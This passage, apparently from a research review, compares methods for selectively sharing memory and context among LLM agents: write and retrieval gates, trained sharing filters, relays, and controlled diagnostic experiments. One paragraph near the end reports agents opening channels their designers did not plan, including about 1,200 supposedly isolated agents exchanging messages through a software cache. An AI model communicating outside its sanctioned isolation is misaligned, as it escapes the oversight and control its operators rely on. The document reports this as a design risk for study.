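RCR filters what agents read from memory. *Learning What to Retain* (Rajib, Zheng and Lou, 2026) also filters what enters it. In its system, Gated-Memory Routing, a program picks a role and a model for each step. A retrieval gate then decides separately for each stored record whether the new agent sees it, based on how well the record matches the question, the role and the model. After the agent writes its step, a write gate decides whether to store it. Another component decides when to stop, and a final agent answers from the stored records.

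The write gate favours steps that are relevant and new. Its score is

$$\omega = \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(y,c) - (1-\lambda)\max_j \mathrm{sim}(y,y_j),$$

where $y$ is the new step, $c$ is the current state of the task, the $y_j$ are the stored steps, and sim measures similarity in meaning. The system learns the weight $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, a step with relevance 0.8 that closely repeats a stored one (similarity 0.9) scores 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12. A slightly less relevant step (0.7) that is mostly new (0.2) scores 0.42 − 0.08 = 0.34. A higher score makes storage more likely, but during training the gate chooses partly at random so that the system can learn from both choices.

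The table shows the effect of removing the gates. GSM-Hard tests school mathematics with awkward numbers, and HumanEval tests coding. Cost is the number of tokens, weighted by the size of the model that handles them.

| Version | GSM-Hard | Cost | HumanEval | Cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Both gates | 70.55% | 0.587 | 89.84% | 0.032 |
| No retrieval gate | 69.22% | 0.488 | 85.94% | 0.034 |
| No write gate | 66.67% | 0.621 | 84.38% | 0.037 |
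| Neither gate | 67.99% | 0.447 | 83.59% | 0.033 |
| Full-history routing | 70.27% | 0.985 | 89.06% | 0.068 |

Removing the retrieval gate lowered scores by 1.33 points on GSM-Hard and 3.90 on HumanEval. Removing the write gate lowered them by 3.88 and 5.46 points, and removing both lowered them by 2.56 and 6.25. Taken alone, these figures suggest that agents do worse when they read everything.

Full-history routing, a separate version that also forwards every earlier step to the next agent, nearly matched the gated system. The HumanEval percentages fit a test of 128 problems, so the gated system led by one problem there. When Rajib and colleagues retrained the gated system three times, its scores typically varied by more than a point on each test, so neither lead is meaningful.

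The discrepancy may have arisen because the version without gates did less work. On GSM-Hard it cost 24% less than the gated system, even though its agents had more to read at each step. It must have taken fewer steps, written less or used smaller models, and any of these could have lowered its accuracy. Full-history routing cost more than twice as much without losing accuracy. The gates therefore look like a good way to save money, but the evidence that they prevent overload is weak. The histories were also short, since the gated system averaged only about three steps per problem.

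### Memory shared by parallel teams

Several teams can work on the same task independently, with a final model choosing among their answers, but the teams often repeat one another's searches. *Learning to Share* (Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) gives three such teams a common memory. After each step, a small language model decides whether to add the result. Each entry contains the full output and a summary of 15 to 20 words. The other teams see only the summary unless they open the entry.

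The researchers trained the small model on complete runs. They rewarded it when a team's final answer was right, gave it a bonus for entries that a team opened in a successful run, and penalized it for admitting too much. The table shows results with GPT-5.1 on AssistantBench (a set of web tasks) and GAIA (which also tests research and tool use).

| What enters the memory | AssistantBench | Time per task | GAIA | Time per task |
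| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Nothing (no sharing) | 24.0% | 1,389 s | 47.9% | 1,005 s |
| Every step | 23.0% | 784 s | 44.2% | 967 s |
| Steps a prompted model approves | 25.7% | 856 s | 45.8% | 853 s |
| Steps the trained model approves | 26.7% | 882 s | 49.1% | 792 s |

Admitting every step made the teams slightly less accurate than sharing nothing, while the trained filter made them slightly more accurate. On GAIA's 165 tasks, teams solved about eight more with the filter than when they admitted every step. With the weaker Qwen3-32B, the filter raised accuracy by 5.6 points over no sharing on both tests.

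The trained filter admitted 84.9% of steps. The prompted model admitted 44.4% and did worse, so the choice of steps seems to matter more than their number. Even when every step was admitted, three teams limited to 30 steps each could produce at most 90 summaries, or about 1,800 words, which is unlikely to have overloaded the agents by length alone. Failed searches and half-finished code may have misled them, or the teams may have copied one another and lost some of the benefit of working independently.

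The trained filter also did better than having each team's lead agent decide what to share. In a GAIA test with Qwen3-32B, accuracy was 30.4% with the filter and 27.9% with the lead agents. Fioresi and colleagues suggest that a lead agent concentrates on its own team's solution, whereas the filter's training rewarded it for predicting what other teams would use.

### Summaries and shortened histories

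A team can also keep everything in condensed form. *Beyond Frameworks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this with GPT-4o on two tasks. In one, agents with different parts of a hospital record predicted where the patient would go after discharge. In the other, agents that each had one piece of evidence checked a claim.

The "full log" in this study contained only the last round of discussion. Agents that wrote their own summaries got the same log plus a digest of all earlier rounds, so they had more information than agents given only the log. In a third arrangement, an instructor agent summarised the discussion, chose who spoke and made the final decision.

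| Task and speaking order | Last round in full | Last round plus own summary | Instructor's summary |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Discharge, all at once | 50.7% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Discharge, fixed order | 57.8% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| Claims, all at once | 49.3% | 81.4% | 86.9% |
| Claims, fixed order | 70.4% | 84.4% | 85.4% |

On the discharge task, summaries made little consistent difference. On the claims task, adding a digest of earlier rounds helped a great deal, which suggests that agents benefit from remembering more of the discussion. The instructor's summaries can't explain much of the instructor-led arrangement's success, because its discussions of claims averaged 1.1 to 1.2 rounds and left almost no history to summarise. Control over who spoke and when to stop probably mattered more.

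The same study contains a small example of overload. A single agent that read only the account of the patient's hospital stay predicted 60.8% of discharges correctly, and one that read every section predicted 57.8%. The extra sections would not have lowered an ideal reader's accuracy. On the claims, though, a single agent with all the evidence scored 90.5%, higher than any team.

Two studies of individual agents compare a shortened history with the complete one. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (Pedada, 2026) tested a memory that keeps task specifications, data formats, tool settings and output rules from earlier sessions and discards the agent's reasoning. Agents had received a formatting rule only once, in an earlier session. They still followed it in all 12 trials with the selective memory, in 8 with the full history and in none without memory. The four extra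 successes could be luck, because if the two methods were equally good, four trials with differing results would all favour the same method one time in eight. The difference in length is more certain, at 3,900 tokens for the selective memory and 7,700 for the full history.

*Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) reports that a GPT-5 agent working through forms did better, and used 63.9% fewer tokens, when it kept only its last five tool calls instead of all of them. Cutting by age suits this task because the older calls described versions of the form that no longer existed. It suits search tasks less well, because a page on bus ranges is still useful after the agent opens the next page.

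### Savings, accuracy and the price of choosing

Most of these methods save resources more reliably than they improve accuracy. The table compares each of three methods with the version of the same system that shares the most information.

| Method | Compared with | Change in accuracy | Change in cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| RCR | Full sharing | +9.0 points (HotPotQA), +8.2 (ALFWorld) | 29% and 37% fewer tokens |
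| Gated-Memory Routing | Full-history routing | +0.3 (GSM-Hard), +0.8 (HumanEval) | 40% and 53% lower |
| Learning to Share | Admitting every step | +3.7 (AssistantBench), +4.9 (GAIA) | 12% more time and 18% less |

Running a selector takes little time. RCR's scoring and selection took 2 of the 91.6 seconds needed for a HotPotQA question, and the yes-or-no model in Learning to Share took about 0.2% of the running time. But preparing the selector's inputs adds work. Writing each summary for the shared memory used about 750 tokens, and Liu and colleagues used an extra agent to turn every output into records for RCR.

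Training is the larger overhead. RCR saves about 1,470 tokens per HotPotQA question. If a team had to produce 1,000 full-sharing runs of 5,100 tokens each to train the scorer, it would need to answer about 3,500 questions to save that many tokens. A company that answers similar questions every day would soon reach that number, but a team writing one report on buses would do better with keyword search or a careful note from the searcher.

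### When the selector drops something the agent needs

At its smallest budget, 512 tokens per agent, RCR scored 71.1 on HotPotQA, 3.5 points below full sharing. The same budget still beat full sharing on ALFWorld and WebShop, so how strict selection can be before it hurts performance depends on the task.

Liu and colleagues also describe how a single scoring mistake can spoil an answer. A team had to name a city with two features. It had to be home to the English-speaking world's oldest university, and one of its rivers had to have the same name as a US state. The scorer rated an outdated note about Cambridge highly, which left no room in the searcher's context for the evidence about the river. The planner had divided the question correctly, but the agent that wrote the answer never received the river evidence. Under full sharing, it would have had both records. The example only illustrates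 the mechanism. Its question has no real answer, because the university is in Oxford, England, and the river evidence concerns Oxford, Ohio.

An agent usually can't tell that a record is missing, so whether the team recovers depends on where the selection error occurred. In Gated-Memory Routing, a record that the retrieval gate hides at one step may still reach a later agent, but a step that the write gate rejects is permanently lost. The write gate rejected about 60% or more of steps on the three tests for which Rajib and colleagues report the rate. This did little harm because every agent had the full problem and could work out a lost step again.

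Parallel teams can recover similarly by repeating a search, which takes more time but doesn't lose the answer. The bus team's writer doesn't have that option if it can't open web pages. It needs either a store of the searcher's pages with a short summary of each, or a way to ask for what it needs before the searcher writes the note. Even with the store, the writer has no reason to open a page if its summary gives the range as 300 kilometres and leaves out the weather.

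## The conditions under which selective sharing wins

Leaving information out of a short message harms the receiving agent only if the agent needed that information and could have found it in the full context. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* expresses this trade-off as a formula and tests it in 18 comparisons between full contexts and short relays.

### What a relay removes and what it loses

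Dividing work among agents does not by itself change the result. If a single agent solves a task in 30 steps, three agents running on the same model can reproduce its work if each does ten steps and passes its whole context to the next. Each agent then starts from the same text the single agent would have had at that point, so the team reaches the same answer. If a team with the same model, instructions and tools does better or worse than the single agent, the cause must be something the agents leave out when they pass on their context.

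To measure this, let $M$ be the context of the agent that has just finished, $m$ the relay it writes, $X$ the next agent's own assignment and starting view, and $Y$ what the next agent has to work out. The relay loss is

$$\Delta(m) = I(M;Y\mid X) - I(m;Y\mid X).$$

Here $I(M;Y\mid X)$ is how much the full context would reduce uncertainty about $Y$ for an agent that already has $X$, and $I(m;Y\mid X)$ is how much the relay reduces it. The loss can't be negative, by the data processing inequality, and it is zero if the relay preserves everything useful. Leaving out a fact the receiver already has in $X$ doesn't increase the loss.

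The researchers then give each relay a score, where lower is better:

$$L(m) = I(M;m) - \beta\, I(m;Y\mid X).$$

The term $I(M;m)$ measures how much of the earlier context the relay keeps, which counts against the relay because the receiver has to read what it keeps. The weight $\beta$ (beta) is the value of one unit of useful information relative to the burden of reading one unit of kept context. The researchers take $\beta$ to be low for weak models, which extra text easily distracts, and high for strong ones.

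Full sharing means sending $m = M$. That relay keeps all the information in the context, written $H(M)$, so it scores $H(M) - \beta I(M;Y\mid X)$. Subtracting the short relay's score gives the gain from using the short relay:

$$G = \bigl[H(M) - I(M;m)\bigr] - \beta\bigl[I(M;Y\mid X) - I(m;Y\mid X)\bigr] = H(M\mid m) - \beta\,\Delta(m).$$

$H(M\mid m)$ is the information the relay removes, useful or not. In an invented example, the context holds 1,000 bits, the next agent needs 50 of them, and the relay keeps 100, including 45 of the 50 needed. The relay removes 900 bits and loses 5 useful ones, so the gain is $900 - 5\beta$, and the relay beats the full context only if $\beta$ is below 180.

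This resembles the earlier condition $c > (1-r)g + k$, without the overhead $k$ of choosing what to send. But the formula assumes rather than shows that surplus context is a burden. Under the formula, a lossless relay wins at any value of $\beta$, even though an ideal reader would do just as well with the full context. The gain is also measured in bits, so a designer can't use it to predict how many more tasks the team will complete. The evidence for the account has to come from the experiments.

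### The 18 comparisons

The researchers divided each task into fixed subtasks and ran them in two ways. In one, each stage read everything from the stages before it. In the other, a fresh agent did each stage and got only a relay, or no relay where the subtasks were independent. Both versions used the same subtasks, model and limit on total steps. The table shows how much better the fresh agents did (0.01 is one percentage point), with models listed from weakest to strongest.

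| Test | What the next agent needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Where the object is | +0.194 | +0.157 | +0.023 |
| Filling in tables from the web (WideSearch) | Almost nothing | +0.079 | +0.063 | +0.028 |
| Trip plans, common sense (TravelPlanner) | The list of cities | +0.011 | +0.183 | +0.028 |
| Shopping (WebShop) | Prices and features of several products | +0.080 | +0.086 | −0.003 |
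| Office tasks (WorkBench) | Exact records, dates and addresses | −0.005 | −0.086 | −0.014 |
| Trip plans, hard constraints (TravelPlanner) | Facts about the whole trip, such as its cost | +0.017 | +0.161 | −0.233 |

Relays helped in all nine comparisons where the needed information was compact, and in four of the nine where it wasn't. The strongest model never gained more than 0.028 from them, and both patterns fit the account.

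Many of the differences are tiny, though. The weakest model's office results differ by only one task in 210. The strongest model gained just three household tasks in 134, but it had little room to improve because it already completed 91% of them with the full context. The only large reversal is on the hard constraints for trip plans, which Qwen3.5-27B met in 88 of 180 plans with the full context and 46 with relays.

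To check that losing information in relays causes harm, the researchers removed needed facts from the relays. On household tasks, they deleted the locations and states of objects. These runs had no worked examples in the prompt, unlike the household runs in the table above.

| What the second stage read | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Everything from the first stage | 17.2% | 37.3% | 88.8% |
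| The relay | 54.5% | 55.2% | 89.5% |
| The relay without locations and states | 53.0% | 53.7% | 84.3% |

Every model did worse with the damaged relay, and the strongest lost the most. But the two weaker models completed only two fewer tasks each, so the relay's information can't explain their large gains. They must have gained from not reading the first stage's record. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded three times as often with almost no information as with all of it, which supports premise 3 of the overload argument in its strongest form. The record's content, as well as its length, may have been a problem, because the first stage could look around but not pick anything up, and a weak model that reads a long record of looking may keep looking.

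On the shopping test, cutting the relay down to the product's name lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 30.3% to 22.5% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 45% to 44%.

### Weak points in the account

The researchers used their own judgment to decide which tasks need only compact information, and they didn't measure $\beta$. This makes the account hard to refute, because someone defending it can explain a relay's failure by saying the task needs a lot of information, and its success by saying the reader is weak.

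The large reversal may also have a simpler cause, which is that the team's design withheld the trip's budget from every agent that chose flights, rooms and restaurants. In one example, the traveller had $1,400. Qwen3.5-27B stayed within that budget when it had the full context, but its team produced a plan costing $1,599. The team failed because its agents were missing one short fact, the budget. They would also have needed to divide it among themselves, but a spending limit for each agent would have been just as short.

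An office task went wrong in a similar way. The user wanted a deadline of "next Friday", and the lookup agent turned this into the wrong date. The relay had no place for the user's phrase or today's date, so the agent that created the task couldn't notice the mistake. The full-context version got the date right. Here too, a few more words in the relay might have prevented the error.

The comparisons provide only limited evidence about teams that broadcast. Their stages ran one after another, so no agent had to read messages from several teammates writing at once, and none could copy a teammate's answer to its own question. The results apply to a broadcast team only to the extent that a long transcript affects its agents as it did the agents in these comparisons.

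Finally, the full-context version is a weak baseline on household tasks. When the prompt included worked examples, a single agent with no prescribed way to organise the task did at least as well as the team.

| Household tasks, with worked examples | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Plain single agent | 67.9% | 85.1% | 99.3% |
| Fixed stages, full context | 48.5% | 67.9% | 91.0% |
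| Fixed stages, relays | 67.9% | 83.6% | 93.3% |

Dividing the task into stages lowered performance, and the relays recovered most of the loss. On web tables, however, where the task splits into parts that hardly depend on one another, the team beat the plain single agent with all three models, by 11, 14 and 3 points.

### How well the reader copes with a full context

Selection helps most when an agent uses a full context badly. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) supports this without relying on a judgement about which tasks are compact. It trained context managers to decide how much of an agent's history to keep during web research. Managers for the stronger agents (GLM and Qwen) kept more and stepped in later, while managers for the weaker ones (DeepSeek and Kimi) compressed more often. A fixed summarising routine helped the weaker agents more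 and made GLM worse.

A designer can check this with the earlier overload test, which adds the full material to a good note. A model's general ability is a poor guide. In *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, GPT-5.4 chose both the right code and the right next action in 77.7% of steps with the full context and 85.3% with a short message from another copy of itself, so even a fairly strong model did better with selected information.

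The same study sent identical messages to eight models. The small Qwen3.5-9B was right in 72.8% of steps, a related model with 397 billion parameters in 68.5%, and MiniMax-M2.5 in only 3.6%. MiniMax usually identified the right code but chose an action that was marked wrong, such as reading a file instead of editing it. A careful agent might well read a file before editing it, so the score probably understates how well MiniMax used the message.

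Which model writes the message also matters. The short messages that lowered Qwen3.5-9B's success rate with software tools to 65.3% came from a stronger model. When another copy of Qwen3.5-9B wrote the messages, the rate was 91.7%. A stronger model can evidently write messages that are less useful to the model reading them. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) also found that conclusions about compression for one model do not necessarily apply to another, so a designer should repeat the test after changing the writing or reading model.

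### Whether the needed information is compact

Someone who knows the answer can test whether the needed information is compact by giving an agent the shortest note they think will do. If the agent does as well with the note as with all the information, the needed information is compact. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs that Anchan and Sen discuss, passes this test easily. A team of agents solved a version of it in a million steps without an error. Each agent made one move and passed on the position of every disk, so no information was lost between agents, and the team voted on each move to catch mistakes.

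A relay can pass this test for the next agent and still fail a later one, so the test has to cover every agent in the chain. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* proves that a relay good enough for the next agent is also good enough for later ones if the next agent's result contains everything they need from the earlier context. For the bus team, a range of 300 kilometres in mild weather may be all the writer needs. A fact-checker who comes after the writer also needs the page the figure came from, which may be missing from both the note and the draft.

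### Whether the roles are separable

Roles are separable if each agent can do its part without knowing how the others did theirs. One way to check this is to score the parts and the whole separately. With Qwen3.5-27B, 19.4% of trip plans passed every common-sense check with relays, compared with 16.7% with the full context. But only 10 of 180 plans passed everything with relays, compared with 21 with the full context. The individual choices were about as sensible with relays, but they fit together less often.

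A task may be separable in one way and not in another. Anchan and Sen describe a test in which a model has to work out many investors' results from long tables of prices. An expert's design, which divided the data by investor among separate agents, raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points. The expert's design also used ordinary code to direct the agents, so separate contexts may not explain the whole gain.

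GPT-4o barely benefited from the expert's design, going from 22.1 to 22.6. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that weaker models gain most. If a model can't do one investor's calculation from a short context, removing the other investors from its context won't help.

### How far the agents' tasks overlap

If two agents work on the same problem, much of what one finds is useful to the other, so there is less irrelevant information to filter out. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) varied how much the agents' problems overlapped in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*. Five copies of a model each had to learn to predict eight hidden mathematical functions by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs, with a limited number of queries per function. A perfect predictor scored 1, and one that always answered zero scored about 0.5. Some groups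 had a shared message board, which the instructions mentioned but didn't ask anyone to use.

The five agents had identical functions and eight queries each, so they could have pooled 40 observations of every function. Three of the 13 models benefited substantially.

| Model | Score without a board | Gain with a board | Messages per group |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | +0.315 | 28.5 |
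| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | +0.113 | 27.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | +0.104 | 35.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | +0.012 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | +0.001 | 0 |

Overlap in their functions affected whether agents kept talking. With 16 queries per function, groups running on Sol posted about the same number of messages before anyone read a teammate's post, whether their agents shared all their functions or none. After that, they posted another 31.8 messages with full overlap and 7.7 with none. Astra's gain in score also depended on overlap, but that comparison is less certain because the researchers measured every gain against agents working alone on the full-overlap functions, which may have been easier or harder than the others.

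Agents working on the same task don't always benefit from sharing information. Fable's agents mostly posted their results after finishing, and when they had 16 or more queries, no teammate read the posts. Sol and Astra gained little with four queries, when they needed help most, because they tended to ask for general advice instead of specific observations. With 32 queries, each agent could learn enough alone. Argon seems to have done best because its agents planned together early. In one run, they waited to use their queries until a teammate reported which inputs mattered, while Astra's agents didn't compare results until they had used seven of their eight queries.

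A designer can test for useful overlap by giving one agent another's findings and checking whether the recipient's score rises. The findings should be evidence rather than conclusions, since sharing conclusions can spread errors. Eichhorn and colleagues' agents could safely pool observations because the outputs were exact. The board experiment compared open sharing with no sharing, so it doesn't show whether a selective board would have done even better.

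A practical problem for selective sharing is that agents may open channels the designer didn't plan, so the real communication graph may have more links than the planned one. In a further test, the researchers removed the board and left a note from an invented agent in a shared folder, asking others to pool their data. Nobody had told the agents about the folder or about each other. Groups running on Sol and Astra still exchanged messages there in every run with four or eight queries, but no agent tried to when the folder was empty. Outside the laboratory, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a software cache in July 2026.

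### Whether the sender can know what matters

Compact information can't help a team if the sender hasn't worked it out. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small games, each with hidden rules that fit in a 300-character note. The weakest model tested reached the goal in 95.8% of games with the designer's note and 0.6% without it.

Liu then ran chains of eight agents, in which each agent played one game and passed a 300-character note to the next. For comparison, a single agent played eight games and kept its whole history. All six models learned less in the chain, where their gains from experience were 19% to 48% smaller than the single agent's. To find out why, Liu changed what the writer and the next player could read. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's results on the ten games with the largest losses.

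| What the player had from earlier games | Average score (0 to 5) |
| :- | :- |
| A note written from the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, written with all earlier games in view | 3.47 |
| The complete record of all earlier games | 4.29 |
| Its own history of playing them | 4.24 |

A fresh agent with the complete record did as well as the one that had played the games, so changing agents did not hurt performance. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Suppose a lamp shows how to set a dial, but a player needs several games to see the pattern. A player who sees only one game has no reason to mention the lamp, and if they leave it out of the note, later players can't compare it with what they see in their own games.

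Letting the writer read the full record recovered 70% of Sol's loss on these games, 82% of GPT-6 Astra's and 40% of the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra's. Those figures probably overstate the benefit, because Liu picked games on which the ordinary chains had done badly, sometimes by chance. Across all 56 games, it recovered 61% of Sol's loss. Asking writers to record their evidence or keep a list of open questions helped little. Raising the note limit to 1,500 characters brought Sol's ordinary chains up to 3.83, presumably because the notes then had room for observations nobody yet understood.

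The complete record still beat the better notes by 0.8 points, whereas in Anchan and Sen's ledger test, notes beat the full history. A likely reason is that a sender can tell from a ledger's rules what will matter later, such as the balance and the amounts on hold, while Liu's players had to discover the rules as they went.

The sender is also less able to know what matters when the task is harder. Sol lost almost nothing on games it could solve within two attempts, and about one point out of five on those that took it more than four. Stronger models had the same problem on harder games. To check whether the sender knows what matters, a team can have it write one note from what it normally sees and another after reading the full record or the receiver's question. If the second note works much better, the team should keep the raw record and let the sender reread it before writing.

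### Finding out which harm a team has

When a team does badly with full sharing, the cause may be overload, errors spreading between agents, or conflicting aims, and each needs a different remedy. A designer can tell them apart by changing only what an agent reads. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses a suitable set-up that swaps one context for another at the same point in a run and keeps the model, prompts, settings, tools and scoring program fixed. The bus team could use this set-up on the writer as follows.

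1. Save the team's state just before the writer starts, on a few hundred reports.
2. Run the writer from each saved state with the searcher's note alone (the selected context).
3. Run it with the note and enough unrelated text to match the length of the thirty pages (the padded context).
4. Run it with the note and the thirty pages (the full context).
5. Have a checker add any needed facts that the note left out, and run the writer with this repaired note.

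Every version should put the writer's assignment last, to avoid the position effect. All versions should have the same reasoning budget, and it is worth recording how much of it the agent uses. Tran and Kiela often raised Gemini's accuracy just by asking it to consider ambiguities before answering, without changing its budget.

Suppose the runs came out like this, with the selected and full scores taken from the earlier invented example:

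| Context | Claims right |
| :- | :- |
| Selected | 78% |
| Padded | 73% |
| Full | 72% |
| Repaired note | 80% |

Padding lowered the score by 5 points, which is the overload from length alone. Repairing the note raised it by 2, which is the relay loss. If these effects add up, a repaired note with padding would score 75%. The full context has the same facts and the same length but scores 72%, so the remaining 3-point loss comes from what the pages contain. Comparing only the padded and full contexts would have shown a 1-point difference and hidden both the relay loss and most of the harm from the pages.

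Errors or distraction could account for those 3 points. The earlier test for copied errors can distinguish the two by replacing false statements with true but unneeded ones. If this recovers the points, the team needs better checking more than shorter contexts. If it doesn't, a better selector should help. If agents have their own goals, the designer can keep the context fixed and tell them to maximise the team's total instead. If that removes the harm, their goals were in conflict.

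Detecting a small difference takes many runs. Suppose the selected context does better on 10 reports out of 100, worse on 5, and the same on the rest. If the two contexts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 30% of the time. With 400 reports and the same proportions, that probability would fall to about 1%.

Testing one agent's step can also miss problems that build up over a run, such as facts that get lost over several notes or agents that persuade each other to make the same mistake. The designer should therefore run the whole team from start to finish under each policy and compare its answers with a vote among agents that work alone and use the same total computation.
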